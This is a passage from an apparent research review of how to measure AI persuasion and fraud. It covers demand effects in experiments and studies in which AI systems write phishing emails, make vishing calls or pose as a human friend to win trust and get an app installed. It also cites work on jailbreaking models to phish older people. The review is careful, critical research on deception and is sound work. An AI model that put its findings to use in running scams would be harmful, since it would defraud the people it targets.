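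Researchers could also measure a chatbot's effect in money by varying the payment for the same action. Suppose they randomly offered people 10 cents, 50 cents or a dollar to run a program, and had a chatbot argue for running it in some of the 10-cent groups. If 20 per cent ran it for 10 cents without the chatbot and 36 per cent ran it for 50 cents, a chatbot that raised the 10-cent figure to 36 per cent would have the same effect as paying each person about 40 cents more. Around the time of the 2010 experiment, criminals could buy control of an infected computer for as little as 3 or 4 cents, so even a modest effect might have been valuable to them.

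Christin and colleagues showed everyone the consent form, so we cannot tell how many people ran the program because they trusted researchers. A version of the study without the form would help separate that trust from the attraction of the money.

### How far the results can be stretched

Researchers seldom have the budget for large stakes. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Cooperative Behavior When the Stakes Are Large*, note that even laboratory experiments with relatively large payoffs pay no more than a few hundred dollars. Some researchers work in poorer countries, where such sums are worth more, but the money still only adds to what participants already have.

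| Experiment | Largest stake | How far the result extends |
|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | $1 | To online studies that replace imaginary money with small change |
| Larney and colleagues (dictator game) | $20 in the median study, about 100 days' wages at most | To gifts from a windfall of tens of dollars, with weak evidence above that |
| *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* | About 200 days' wages | To accepting a poor offer of new money |
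| Cherry and colleagues | $40 | To small anonymous gifts from money earned in the study |
| Enke and colleagues | $130, about a month's income | To reasoning errors when a month's income depends on the answer |
| Christin and colleagues | $1 payment | To risky tasks for small payments on a work platform |

In most of these experiments, the worst outcome for participants was earning less from the researchers. A student in Nairobi who answered incorrectly missed out on a month's income but kept the money they already had. People may be far more careful with their own savings, but fear of losing them could also make people panic, which is what scammers posing as a bank's fraud department want. Only Christin and colleagues had participants risk something they owned, and those participants could not know how much they stood to lose.

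Fraudsters can also work up to a life-changing sum in steps, for example by asking for £50, returning a small profit and then asking for £500. Each request may look reasonable next to the one before, so people who are wary of large sums might become cautious too late.

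## Experiments that reveal the study's aim or change its framing

To measure a demand effect directly, researchers can tell some participants what result they hope to see and check whether those participants behave differently. De Quidt and colleagues did this in 2016 and 2017 with about 19,000 people in seven online experiments. The 11 tasks included dividing $1 with another participant, deciding how much to invest in a risky project, and pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes.

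### Asking participants for a favour

The messages came in a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the researchers told participants that they would "do us a favor" by giving, investing or working more than they normally would. In the weak version, they said only that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more than usual. Other participants received the same messages with "less" in place of "more". The table shows the difference between the "more" and "less" groups on some of the tasks, in standard deviations.

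| Task | Strong message | Weak message |
|---|---|---|
| Returning money in a trust game | 1.02 | 0.29 |
| Pressing keys for no extra pay | 0.78 | −0.07 |
| Dividing $1 (dictator game) | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Sending money in a trust game | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Investing in a risky project | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Pressing keys for a bonus | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.60 | 0.13 |

A plain statement of what the researchers expected had less than a quarter of the effect of asking for a favour.

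In the dictator game, people gave away 28 per cent of the dollar when they saw no message, 43 per cent when the researchers asked them to give more, and 25 per cent when the researchers asked them to give less. Perhaps people were reluctant to do the researchers a favour at another participant's expense, or many were already giving nothing. Either way, goodwill towards the researchers raised giving more easily than it lowered it, and in a study of charitable donations, researchers also try to get people to give more.

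After the strong messages, 65 per cent of the "more" group and 24 per cent of the "less" group said they thought the researchers wanted to find large gifts, compared with 54 and 23 per cent after the weak messages. The weak messages changed these beliefs about three-quarters as much as the strong ones did, but changed giving only about a third as much. Much of the strong messages' effect seems to have come from the request for help rather than from knowing the aim. AI persuasion studies rarely ask for a favour so openly, although Google DeepMind came close when it told participants in its finance experiments that investing the extra £1 would help to test the platform.

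Paying for key presses made people respond less to the strong message. But in three other tasks, people responded about as much when deciding about real money as when the money was imaginary. De Quidt and colleagues suggest that the real sums may have been too small to matter. Women responded to the strong message somewhat more than men, and attentive participants more than inattentive ones. A nationally representative panel responded about as much as MTurk workers did, so the demand effect was not limited to workers who depend on good ratings.

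### Knowing the aim without being asked to help

Political scientists have found even less evidence of demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news articles from outlets with different political leanings. In another, they read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether the United States should attack it. The researchers told some participants that the country was a democracy and expected this group to be less willing to support an attack.

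Before the experiments, the researchers gave some participants a hint about the hypothesis and told others the hypothesis in full. In one survey, they told different groups to expect opposite results and gave each group a plausible reason. None of these messages moved the results towards the stated hypothesis.

One likely reason is that many people took little notice. A third of participants who were told nothing about the hypothesis still picked the correct one from a list of six or seven. Stating the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 14 percentage points in one of the first experiments and 19 in another. If 19 more people in every 100 know the aim, and each changes their answer by 10 points to help, the average changes by less than 2 points.

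Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among MTurk workers, the offer increased the effect of calling the country a democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect in an experiment on welfare by 5 points, though the second increase was only borderline significant. The same bonus had no detectable effect on participants from the survey company Qualtrics, who were less attentive to the messages. At least some MTurk workers can evidently confirm a hypothesis when paid to, but they don't seem to do so otherwise.

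These results don't rule out that perceptive participants had already guessed the hypothesis and were helping to confirm it. Mummolo and Peterson therefore took people who had correctly guessed one experiment's hypothesis without a hint and measured the treatment effect among them in the next experiment. The effect was 6 points larger than among the other participants, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference were real and entirely due to demand, it would inflate the average effect only from about 18 to about 21 points. A 3-point bias would matter little for the AI's 21.3-point effect in the donation experiment, but it would account for over half of the 4.9-point effect in the first petition experiment.

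*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people on Prolific: a dictator game, a moral dilemma and an intervention designed to change attitudes towards a group. Knowing the hypothesis had no detectable effect in any of the three, including the intervention, which is closer to a persuasion study than anything de Quidt and colleagues tested. But if the experiments were of similar size and each had two equal groups, they could easily have missed effects below about 0.2 standard deviations.

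### Trying to reverse a finding

A demand effect could be real but too small to change a study's conclusion. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* by imagining a dishonest researcher who uses the favour wording to undermine a well-established result. They recruited 236 students from a university laboratory's pool, 756 MTurk workers and 732 people on Prolific, all of whom took part online.

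In one task, the students decided how much of $20 to give to a food bank. In one condition, a one-for-one match doubled their gifts. When the researchers asked for no favours, the food bank received $7.65 more per student with the match than without it. They then tried to eliminate this difference by asking students, as a favour, to give less with the match and more without it. The difference shrank by only about a fifth, to $6.20.

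The attempts at sabotage also failed in the other tasks where previous research had found a clear effect, among both the students and the online participants. They succeeded only online, in a task where the expected effect was zero. In that task, people chose how much of a payment to postpone by a week in return for 20 per cent interest. Whether the earlier payment date is today or tomorrow normally makes no difference to their choice, but opposite requests for favours created a statistically significant one.

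If an AI raises no more money than a bare request does, its true effect is zero. Large online samples make even a small bias statistically significant, so a study with 8,000 participants could wrongly find that such an AI works. Demand characteristics are therefore much more likely to produce a false finding that an AI has some effect than a false finding that it has a large one.

### Why the results differ

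| Study | Message | Participants | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Quidt and colleagues | Request for a favour | MTurk | Gap of 0.60 standard deviations between opposite requests |
| De Quidt and colleagues | Statement of what the researchers expect | MTurk | Gap of 0.13 |
| Winichakul and colleagues | Request for a favour | MTurk | Gap of 0.23 |
| Winichakul and colleagues | Request for a favour | Prolific | Gap of 0.20 |
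| Winichakul and colleagues | Request for a favour | Students | Rise of 0.10 (borderline) when asked for more, no clear fall when asked for less |
| Mummolo and Peterson | Statement of the hypothesis | MTurk and Qualtrics | None detected |
| *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects* | Statement of the hypothesis | Prolific | None detected |

The wording of the message explains much of the pattern. Participants' responses change little or not at all when they only learn what the researchers expect, but often change more when the researchers directly ask them for help.

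The same kind of request had a much smaller effect in Winichakul and colleagues' study than in the earlier one by de Quidt and colleagues. Winichakul and colleagues collected their MTurk data at the end of 2020, and suggest that the workers may have changed since 2016, that the tasks differed, or that better quality controls were available by then. They also made a vaguer request, asking participants to "take a higher action" than normal, whereas de Quidt and colleagues named the action, such as giving more to the other participant. Someone setting a price for a lottery ticket may not immediately see what a higher action would be.

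Tasks also differ in how easily participants can give researchers the result they expect. Participants in the experiment on nuclear weapons saw only one description of the country, so those who wanted to help had to work out how the researchers expected that description to change their answer. In a dictator game, they only have to move a slider. Filling in a donation form after a conversation about Save the Children is just as simple, and the expected response is even more obvious. The dictator game is therefore probably a better guide to donation studies than the political surveys.

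By the same reasoning, the demand effect on donations is probably closer to the 0.25 standard deviations that the weak message produced in the dictator game than to zero. It could be larger if participants feel that the researchers are asking for their help.

### Setting bounds on a persuader's effect

De Quidt and colleagues designed their messages partly as a tool for other researchers. If one message pushes people above what they would naturally do and the opposite message pushes them below it, their natural behaviour must lie somewhere in between. The same reasoning gives limits for a treatment effect:

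lower bound = AI group asked for less − control group asked for more

upper bound = AI group asked for more − control group asked for less.

In an example with invented numbers, participants can donate any part of a £1 bonus. Without any message from the researchers, they give 30p after talking with an AI and 20p after a neutral chat, so the measured effect is 10p. The researchers then add messages.

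| | Asked to give less | No message | Asked to give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 27p | 30p | 33p |
| Neutral chat | 18p | 20p | 22p |

The lower bound is 27p − 22p = 5p and the upper bound is 33p − 18p = 15p. If the messages are strong enough, at least 5p of the 10p effect would remain even under severe demand effects in opposite directions. Researchers who worry only about overstating the effect can leave out the two groups that give the upper bound.

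Bounds are often wide. In the key-pressing task, paying one cent per 100 points raised the average score by 546 points. The strong messages gave bounds of 175 to 953 points for that effect, so it was clearly positive but its size was very uncertain. Bounds from weak messages are narrower but less certain to contain the true value.

The $1 dictator game gives a rough idea of such bounds for the real experiments on donations. Opposite messages changed giving in that game by 6.6 per cent of the dollar with the weak wording and 18.1 per cent with the strong. If they would have changed donations by the same amounts in every condition, the lower bound is the measured effect minus 6.6 or 18.1 points.

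| Comparison | Measured effect | Lower bound, weak message | Lower bound, strong message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and neutral chat, donation experiment | 21.3 | 14.7 | 3.2 |
| AI and canvassers, donation experiment | 14.7 | 8.1 | −3.4 |
| Canvassers and neutral chat, donation experiment | 6.6 | 0.0 | −11.5 |
| AI and neutral chat, first petition experiment | 4.9 | −1.7 | −13.2 |

A lower bound of zero or less means that demand could account for the whole effect. These figures are only an illustration, because they ignore sampling error and rely partly on data from a game without a persuader. They suggest that the AI's effect in the donation experiment is too large for ordinary demand to explain, but that the canvassers' effect and the AI's effect in the petition experiment are small enough that demand could explain them. De Quidt and colleagues consider the weak messages the more realistic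 guide to demand in a typical experiment.

### When the chatbot makes the request

The method may not work in a study where the chatbot itself asks for money. Participants must learn at least as much about the researchers' wishes from the messages as from the rest of the study. A single sentence can easily achieve that in a dictator game, but it is harder after a chatbot supplied by the researchers has spent ten minutes arguing for a donation.

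De Quidt and colleagues give a formula for how participants combine the two. Applied to a donation study, it becomes

belief = (cue + message) ÷ (1 + cue × message).

The belief ranges from −1 (participants are certain that the researchers want small gifts) to 1 (they are certain that the researchers want large ones). The cue is the impression the study itself gives, and the message is the added instruction. Both are measured on the same scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the conversation with the AI is a cue of 0.8, the neutral chat is a cue of 0.1, and the messages have a strength of 0.4 in either direction.

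| | Belief when asked to give less | Belief when asked to give more |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Neutral chat | −0.31 | 0.48 |

People in the AI group who hear that the researchers want small donations still believe, on balance, that they want large ones. They believe this more strongly than people in the control group who hear that the researchers want large donations (0.59 compared with 0.48). If both groups are equally keen to please, the wish to please then raises donations more in the AI group than in the control group, so the supposed lower bound is above the true effect.

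The opposite messages also change beliefs by only 0.32 in the AI group, compared with 0.79 in the control group. People in the AI group responded less because they had already decided from the conversation what the researchers wanted, so their small response doesn't show that they cared little about the researchers' wishes.

Researchers can check whether a message about the study's aim changed participants' beliefs by asking them afterwards what they think the aim was, as de Quidt and colleagues did. If most of the AI group still thinks the researchers want large gifts after reading a message that says the opposite, the message was too weak.

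But a stronger message can damage the persuasion itself. Someone who has just heard a chatbot praise a charity, and then reads that the researchers would like people to give less, may wonder whether the chatbot was telling the truth. If donations fell for that reason, the lower bound would be too low and make the AI look less persuasive than it was. De Quidt and colleagues warn that their method can fail if a message changes what people would naturally do, and that the favour wording may not suit studies of altruism towards the experimenter. Donating is close to such altruism when a participant sees the chatbot as the researchers' own fundraiser.

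The best compromise is probably to leave the conversation unchanged and tell participants what the researchers expect just before the donation form, without mentioning the charity. The message could be, for example, "We expect people who use this form to give less than they normally would."

In the model, participants weigh an instruction to do as they like, such as "there are no right or wrong answers", against everything else they have noticed. The instruction therefore weakens the demand effect but usually doesn't remove it.

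Even successful bounds would cover only goodwill towards the researchers. They would leave out trust in the platform, which can inflate the compliance rate even when demand effects are tiny. Some participants may also donate because they don't want to disappoint a friendly chatbot, but this belongs in the estimate, since a scammer's chatbot could exploit the same feeling.

### Opinions ten months later

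A delayed follow-up can also test for demand. If people agreed only to please the researchers, the effect on their answers should disappear once they no longer feel pressure to agree. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited people from their three experiments on policy attitudes to rate the same issues again, and 2,782 did so. The table shows the effect on their attitudes compared with a neutral chat, in points on a 100-point scale.

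| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95 per cent confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The 1.9-point effect that remained is good evidence that politeness and careless answers don't account for the AI's whole effect. It is not conclusive, because the same researchers asked the same questions in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Some participants may have remembered which side the chatbot took and again given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, the AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than that of the human persuaders (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4), even though people who had talked with a human had much the same reason to give such answers.

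The 11 points that disappeared are harder to interpret, because genuine changes of mind fade too. The AI may have changed opinions by the full 12.9 points, of which about 15 per cent lasted. Or it may have changed them by 3.8 points, of which half lasted, while the other 9.1 points came from demand. Either would leave 1.9 points at the follow-up, so that result can't show which happened.

The immediate results are more informative on this point. If demand added the same number of points for human and AI persuaders, it can't have added more than the humans' entire 7.3-point effect, unless the humans moved people away from the position they argued for. That leaves at least 5.6 points of the AI's effect that demand can't explain. Slowing the AI to human speed and shortening its messages reduced its effect by 4.2 points, although participants could still easily see which side it was on. The slower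 version made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. A wish to please the researchers wouldn't obviously depend on the number of facts, so this supports a real effect of what the AI said. But an AI that argues harder could also make the study's aim plainer, in which case demand would not be equal for human and AI persuaders.

None of this carries over to money, since the follow-up to the donation experiment found no lasting effect.

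A better test would be a follow-up within days, in what looks like an unrelated survey from another organisation. Participants would have had little time to forget the arguments and would have no obvious reason to connect the questions with the chatbot. An immediate drop in the measured persuasion effect would then suggest demand effects, while a slow decline over the following months would suggest forgetting.

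### Role play and announced topics

Mummolo and Peterson conclude that researchers often don't need to deceive participants to prevent demand effects. Relying on that conclusion is risky in studies of scams. Knowing that a survey is about political bias doesn't help participants judge whether an article is accurate, but participants who know that a study is about phishing can infer that some of the messages are probably fake. They then have reason to be more careful, even if they don't care what the researchers want.

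Role play makes participants less cautious. Participants who are asked to imagine being an office worker and are given an invented bank card lose nothing if they make a mistake.

The rule for when people comply shows how much these framing choices could matter. In the earlier example of a message asking for card details, £200 was at risk and a participant who trusted the platform put the chance of fraud at 0.1 per cent. Suppose the researchers announce that half the messages are fraudulent. The table shows the participant's expected loss from complying.

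| | Topic not announced | Half the messages announced as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own card | 20p | £100 |
| Invented card in a role play | Nothing | Nothing |

At home, the same person expected to lose £60. Hiding the topic therefore makes the participant far more trusting than they would be at home, while announcing it makes them more suspicious. Role play removes the financial reason for caution in both cases.

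People in a role play may still be careful, because they want to look competent or think their character would be careful. But they may also follow instructions they would question on their own computer, which could help explain why Lit and colleagues' volunteers took so much bad advice about an imaginary employer's laptop.

Some studies combine the two kinds of framing. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* knew beforehand that the phishing messages were simulated. This gave them reason to look for tricks, which would lower compliance, but they also knew that falling for a message couldn't hurt them, which would raise it. The net bias could go either way.

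Announcing the topic can also change which persuader looks most dangerous. A message that relies on panic may lose its force once people expect a trick and take their time. One that closely imitates a genuine email may keep more of its force, because even suspicious readers have little to notice. A study that announces its topic mainly measures how well people can spot a fake when they are looking for one, which most scam victims were not doing when the message arrived.

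One experiment could measure how much role play and knowing the study's topic each change the rate at which participants comply with phishing messages. Each participant would receive £5 in an online account for an earlier task. Researchers would then send either an AI's message or an ordinary phishing message asking for a password. Half the participants would use their own account and half an invented one, and researchers would tell half of each group beforehand that the study was about phishing. They could then test whether the AI's advantage over the ordinary message holds in all four groups. Afterwards, they could return any money that participants appeared to lose.

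## Studies that hide the test from the people in it

Researchers can hide what a study is about, which messages belong to it, or both. *Engineered Persuasion* hid neither, and its phishing messages were openly simulated. Other researchers disclosed less. Some warned participants about fraud in general, some told them only that emails would arrive, and one team said it was studying how people form relationships online.

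### Phone calls to a pretend secretary

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, studied vishing, or phishing by phone. They recruited 240 people on Prolific and paid them £12 an hour for a session of about 15 minutes. All spoke English as their first language and had agreed to receive invitations to studies that involve deception.

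Each participant played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls from AI voice systems. Two calls were harmless, and in the other the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct number, or the secretary's login details or social security number, all of them fictitious. Participants knew that the calls were part of the study, but not that the callers were AI systems or that one call was malicious.

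The researchers recruited four groups of 60 in succession and gave each a more explicit warning than the last. In total, 124 participants (52 per cent) disclosed the item the caller was trying to get. The table shows how many people disclosed each item, out of 20 per item in each group.

| Instructions to the group | Chief executive's number | Social security number | Login details | Share of the group |
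|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 | 14 | 14 | 77% |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 58% |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 8 | 8 | 7 | 38% |
| Be careful, because criminals have attacked the company by phone | 6 | 8 | 6 | 33% |

The examples in the third group's instructions included direct phone numbers, and disclosure of the chief executive's number fell by more than half. Many people in the first two groups probably didn't realise the number was confidential. A real secretary would know the employer's rules, so the 77 per cent mostly reflects how helpful people are when researchers ask them to play a helpful employee. It is more worrying that 33 per cent still gave way after hearing about attacks by phone, but they too were protecting invented secrets for an invented company. Because the groups took part one after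 another, they may have differed in ways other than the warning.

The researchers rejected 20 people who had let a call go to an answering machine. In a real attack, ignoring the call would have protected them. Counting them as having disclosed nothing would lower the overall disclosure rate from 52 to 48 per cent.

Hiding the AI didn't work very well. When Figueiredo and colleagues revealed that the callers had been AI systems, 82 per cent of participants said they had noticed at once or after a few exchanges. Even if all of the other 18 per cent disclosed the information, about two-thirds of those who disclosed it must have said they had noticed the AI. Some of them may not have suspected an AI until they were told. Others may have recognised it but had no reason to hang up, because they were being paid to answer the calls.

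Successful calls were shorter than the average scam call (92 seconds versus 109). The researchers suggest that longer calls give people more chances to notice something wrong. But the AI ended the call once it had the information, which would make successful calls shorter even if nobody became suspicious over time. The experiment had no human callers, so it cannot show whether the AI was better or worse than a human fraudster.

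### Phishing emails at work

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) added the experiment in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* to the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The 7,741 employees tested had not volunteered and were not paid for taking part. They knew that a test was coming but not when. They first got an email with training material and advice to delete anything suspicious. A week later, the researchers began sending the phishing emails, spread over two weeks, and recorded who clicked on the link.

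Unlike a Prolific worker, an employee who received one of these emails couldn't assume it was harmless, because it might have come from the training, a colleague or a criminal. The university's administration and personnel council required the briefing, which made people more suspicious than usual, a bias that Czybik and colleagues acknowledge. On the other hand, the researchers arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter, which might otherwise have stopped some of them.

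AI wrote personalised emails to 3,310 employees, one for each, and a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same for another 100. The rest received one of two standard emails. The paper reports that the AI's emails got almost three times as many clicks as the standard ones, but that comparison isn't entirely fair because personalised emails could only go to people with public information online, while most of the standard emails went to people without any. The last column of the table therefore includes only people with public information. Its figures for standard emails are averages of the click rates reported for three subgroups.

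| Email | Click rate, everyone | Click rate, people with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human expert | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Standard, written by AI | 3.7% | about 6.8% |
| Standard, written by a human | 4.1% | about 4.9% |

(The paper gives 10.0 per cent for the AI's personalised emails because it divides by emails sent. The rates here all use emails delivered.)

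Among comparable people, the AI's personalised emails were clicked about 1.5 times as often as its standard email and about twice as often as the human's standard email. These ratios are uncertain because only about 300 people with public information received each standard email, but they are probably a better guide than the threefold difference.

The human expert did far better than the AI. With only 99 delivered emails, the expert's true rate could be from about 17 to 34 per cent, but even the bottom of that range is well above the AI's 10.4 per cent. The researchers used open models run on their own machines, so a stronger model might close the gap. The expert also spent up to seven minutes on each email, which would be impractical for thousands of targets.

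Phishing tests sent to employees' own inboxes have produced very different click rates in other workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite a trial by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 participants, in which click rates exceeded 30 per cent, particularly in smaller companies.

### Volunteers who expected emails

Volunteers in two other experiments were told to expect emails, but phishing was not mentioned. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), 108 older people from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails. Each received one to three phishing emails written by AI models. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked on a link.

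Heiding and Lermen describe the people who clicked as "compromised", but nobody entered a password or lost money. With so few clicks, the true click rate could be from about 6 to 18 per cent. They think that knowing about the study and receiving several emails within days may have made people more cautious than usual, which would have lowered the rate.

The 11 per cent may also look high next to the workplace figures because it counts people instead of emails. About 4.5 per cent of the 268 emails led to a click, which is close to the rate for standard emails at TU Braunschweig. The older volunteers were therefore not obviously easier to fool than university employees, though a computer club may attract unusually careful older people. The study also had no comparison group that received emails written by humans, and the numbers for each AI model were too small to rank the models reliably.

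Students and others around several universities were much more likely to click. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists for a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their university and field of work. The researchers told them they would use this information to send "targeted marketing emails", but did not say that the emails would be phishing or that they would track clicks.

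| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by a human | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, which is enough to show that the AI's emails did better than the ordinary one, but not that the AI equalled the experts. The true difference between the AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also had a harder task, because they sent the same email to everyone in their group while the AI wrote a different one for each person. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates, so it isn't evidence about newer models despite its later date.

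Thus, 54 per cent of people clicked on AI-personalised emails in one experiment and 10 per cent did in the other. The earlier participants had signed up to receive emails that matched their interests, so clicking on one was natural. The emails also offered research opportunities, which many students want. The employees had just been warned against exactly this kind of email. The two experiments also used different AI models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from what people knew.

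The real gap may be larger. Only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked on a phishing link or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have opened the emails.

### A week of messages from two strangers

In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend people online for weeks and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked in such scams, then ran a small experiment to test whether an AI could gain trust in the same way. The participants did not know that the experiment was related to fraud.

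The researchers recruited participants from one author's university and related networks, and offered a modest payment to those who completed all seven days and a final survey. Participants believed the study was about online communication and relationships. They had to message two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member and the other was an AI instructed to deny being one. The researchers kept the conversations platonic.

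On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless mobile app. Of the 22 people in the analysis, 46 per cent (ten people) installed the AI's app and 18 per cent (four people) installed the human's.

Participants also rated how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored significantly higher on overall trust (p = 0.007). It also scored higher on emotional trust and sense of connection, but its higher scores on reliability and on trust in online conversation were not statistically significant.

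#### How strong is the evidence?

Gressel and colleagues call the AI's lead in app installations significant, but report a statistical test only for the trust ratings. Because every participant met both partners, the result of a test on installations would depend on how many people installed only one of the two apps. The paper doesn't give that number, but the gap of six people leaves only a few possibilities. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if people were equally likely to install either app.

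| Installed only the human's app | Installed only the AI's app | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.18 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The result is suggestive, but chance could explain it.

The human and the AI also recommended different apps, a puzzle app and a productivity app respectively, and gave different pretexts. The AI had mentioned its app two days earlier as something it was helping a friend improve, so installing it could feel like a favour. Some people would also prefer a productivity app to a puzzle. The researchers could have separated the persuader's effect from the app's by having each partner recommend each app to half of the participants.

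A third weakness is that 10 of the 32 people who began the main study withdrew, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. If none of the ten would have installed either app, the rates would be about a third lower, at 31 per cent for the AI and about 13 per cent for the human, though the ratio between them would be the same. Real targets also lose interest, and they are not paid to stay until the seventh day. The withdrawals might also affect the comparison between the AI and the human if people who disliked the AI were more likely to leave.

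The human partners had six hours of training and did the work as part of their ordinary jobs. Gressel and colleagues say that real scammers have months of practice and are often under threat of punishment, so the human result of four people persuaded probably underestimates what scammers can achieve.

Participants sent between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages to the AI. They may have found it better company, but it may also have been more available than a member of staff with set working hours. Either advantage would help a criminal, but for a researcher comparing skill at persuasion, availability is a separate advantage that a group of human scammers could match by working in shifts.

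#### What participants knew about their partners

The researchers hid the purpose of the study well, but both partners introduced themselves at the start as part of the study team. When one of them asked participants to install an app a week later, participants had good reason to believe it was safe, so the perceived chance of fraud in the rule for when people comply was close to zero. On the last day, the AI also mentioned that the study was about to end, so some people may have seen the app as one more task to finish before payment.

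This probably raised compliance with both partners, so the 46 per cent is a poor forecast of what strangers could achieve. It is a weaker explanation for the difference between the partners, unless participants thought one request was more official than the other.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since odd replies look more suspicious once people know the truth. Some participants did have doubts during the week and dismissed them. But others may have suspected the AI all along and kept quiet, as in the "pact of ignorance" that Orne described. They might then have installed the app mainly to help the research, rather than because they trusted a new friend.

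### From 22 volunteers to a claim about fraud

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites the two percentages without most of these details, calling them "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators" at building trust and getting people to comply. Its discussion doesn't mention that the request was for a harmless app, that 22 people took part or that the human operators were university staff. Its abstract uses the figures to argue that people can no longer rely on noticing fakes and that organisations should protect the moment of decision instead.

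Gressel and colleagues made this reading easier by saying in their abstract that the AI achieved higher compliance than "human operators", a term they also use for the people who run real scams. Later in the paper, they say that the 46 per cent reflects trust and does not predict financial losses.

Ashraf also predicts that scams involving AI will succeed more often when they last several days than when they involve a single contact, and cites the same figures in support. But the experiment compared an AI partner with a human one when each had seven days, so it cannot show whether a longer scam works better than a short one.

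Over a week, an AI gained more trust than briefly trained staff did. More people also installed the app it recommended, but the apps differed and the gap in installs could be due to chance. These results still matter because a scammer doesn't need an AI that beats the best human. An AI that does about as well could be worth using if it is cheaper or can talk to more people at once.

### Clicks, disclosures and payments

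The rates from these experiments are easy to line up next to those from ordinary paid studies.

| Study | What participants knew | What they did | Rate with AI | Rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | They were chatting with a helpful bot | Clicked on a link | 18–43% | None |
| Google, 2024 | They were chatting with a helpful bot | Ran unknown code | 4–17% | None |
| Google DeepMind, public policy | Non-profits were partners in the research (untrue) | Gave money to an invented non-profit | 15% | 12% after flip cards |
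| Figueiredo and colleagues | They were acting as a secretary | Disclosed invented secrets | 52% | None |
| Czybik and colleagues | Phishing training was coming | Clicked on a link | 10% | 24% with a human expert |
| Heiding and Lermen | It was a study on emails | Clicked on a link | 11% | None |
| Heiding and colleagues | Targeted marketing emails would come | Clicked on a link | 54% | 54% with human experts |
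| Gressel and colleagues | It was a study of online relationships | Installed an app | 46% | 18% with a human partner |

The table doesn't show that hiding a test makes people more or less compliant. The highest and lowest rates for clicking on a link both come from studies that hid which emails were tests, and the rates on Prolific fall between them. Rates for different actions are even harder to compare, because the actions require different things of people and lead to different losses.

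People click on links all day, and they can close the page if it looks wrong. Most fraud victims lose money only if they do something else after clicking, such as typing a password or approving a transfer. None of the email experiments measured these later steps.

An email that gets more clicks may bring in less money. Suppose that 20 per cent of people click on email A and 5 per cent of those go on to pay, while 8 per cent click on email B and 25 per cent of those pay. Then 1 person in 100 pays after receiving A, and 2 in 100 pay after receiving B. An email that promises something amusing might resemble A, while one about an overdue bill might resemble B. A study that counts only clicks would wrongly rank A above B.

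Disclosing information differs from clicking because people can't take back what they have said. The harm depends on the information. A direct phone number may only help a criminal prepare another call, while login details could give immediate access to the company's systems. In the voice-call experiment, 49 of 80 people gave away the chief executive's number and 35 gave away the login details. But the AI often interrupted people who were spelling out a password, so the difference may be partly technical and doesn't show that people were more careful with the more valuable information.

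Installing an app could be more dangerous than clicking on a link, but the app in the seven-day experiment came from an ordinary app store, which people may reasonably trust to remove dangerous software. A fake investment app that asks for a bank transfer would give people another chance to reconsider.

A payment takes money from the victim immediately, and other people may prevent it. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction. That scam would count as a success in a study of clicks or intentions, but not in a record of losses.

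The figure in the table closest to a payment is the 15 per cent who gave bonus money to an invented non-profit. None of the studies listed measured whether people would send their own savings to a stranger.

### How much researchers may hide

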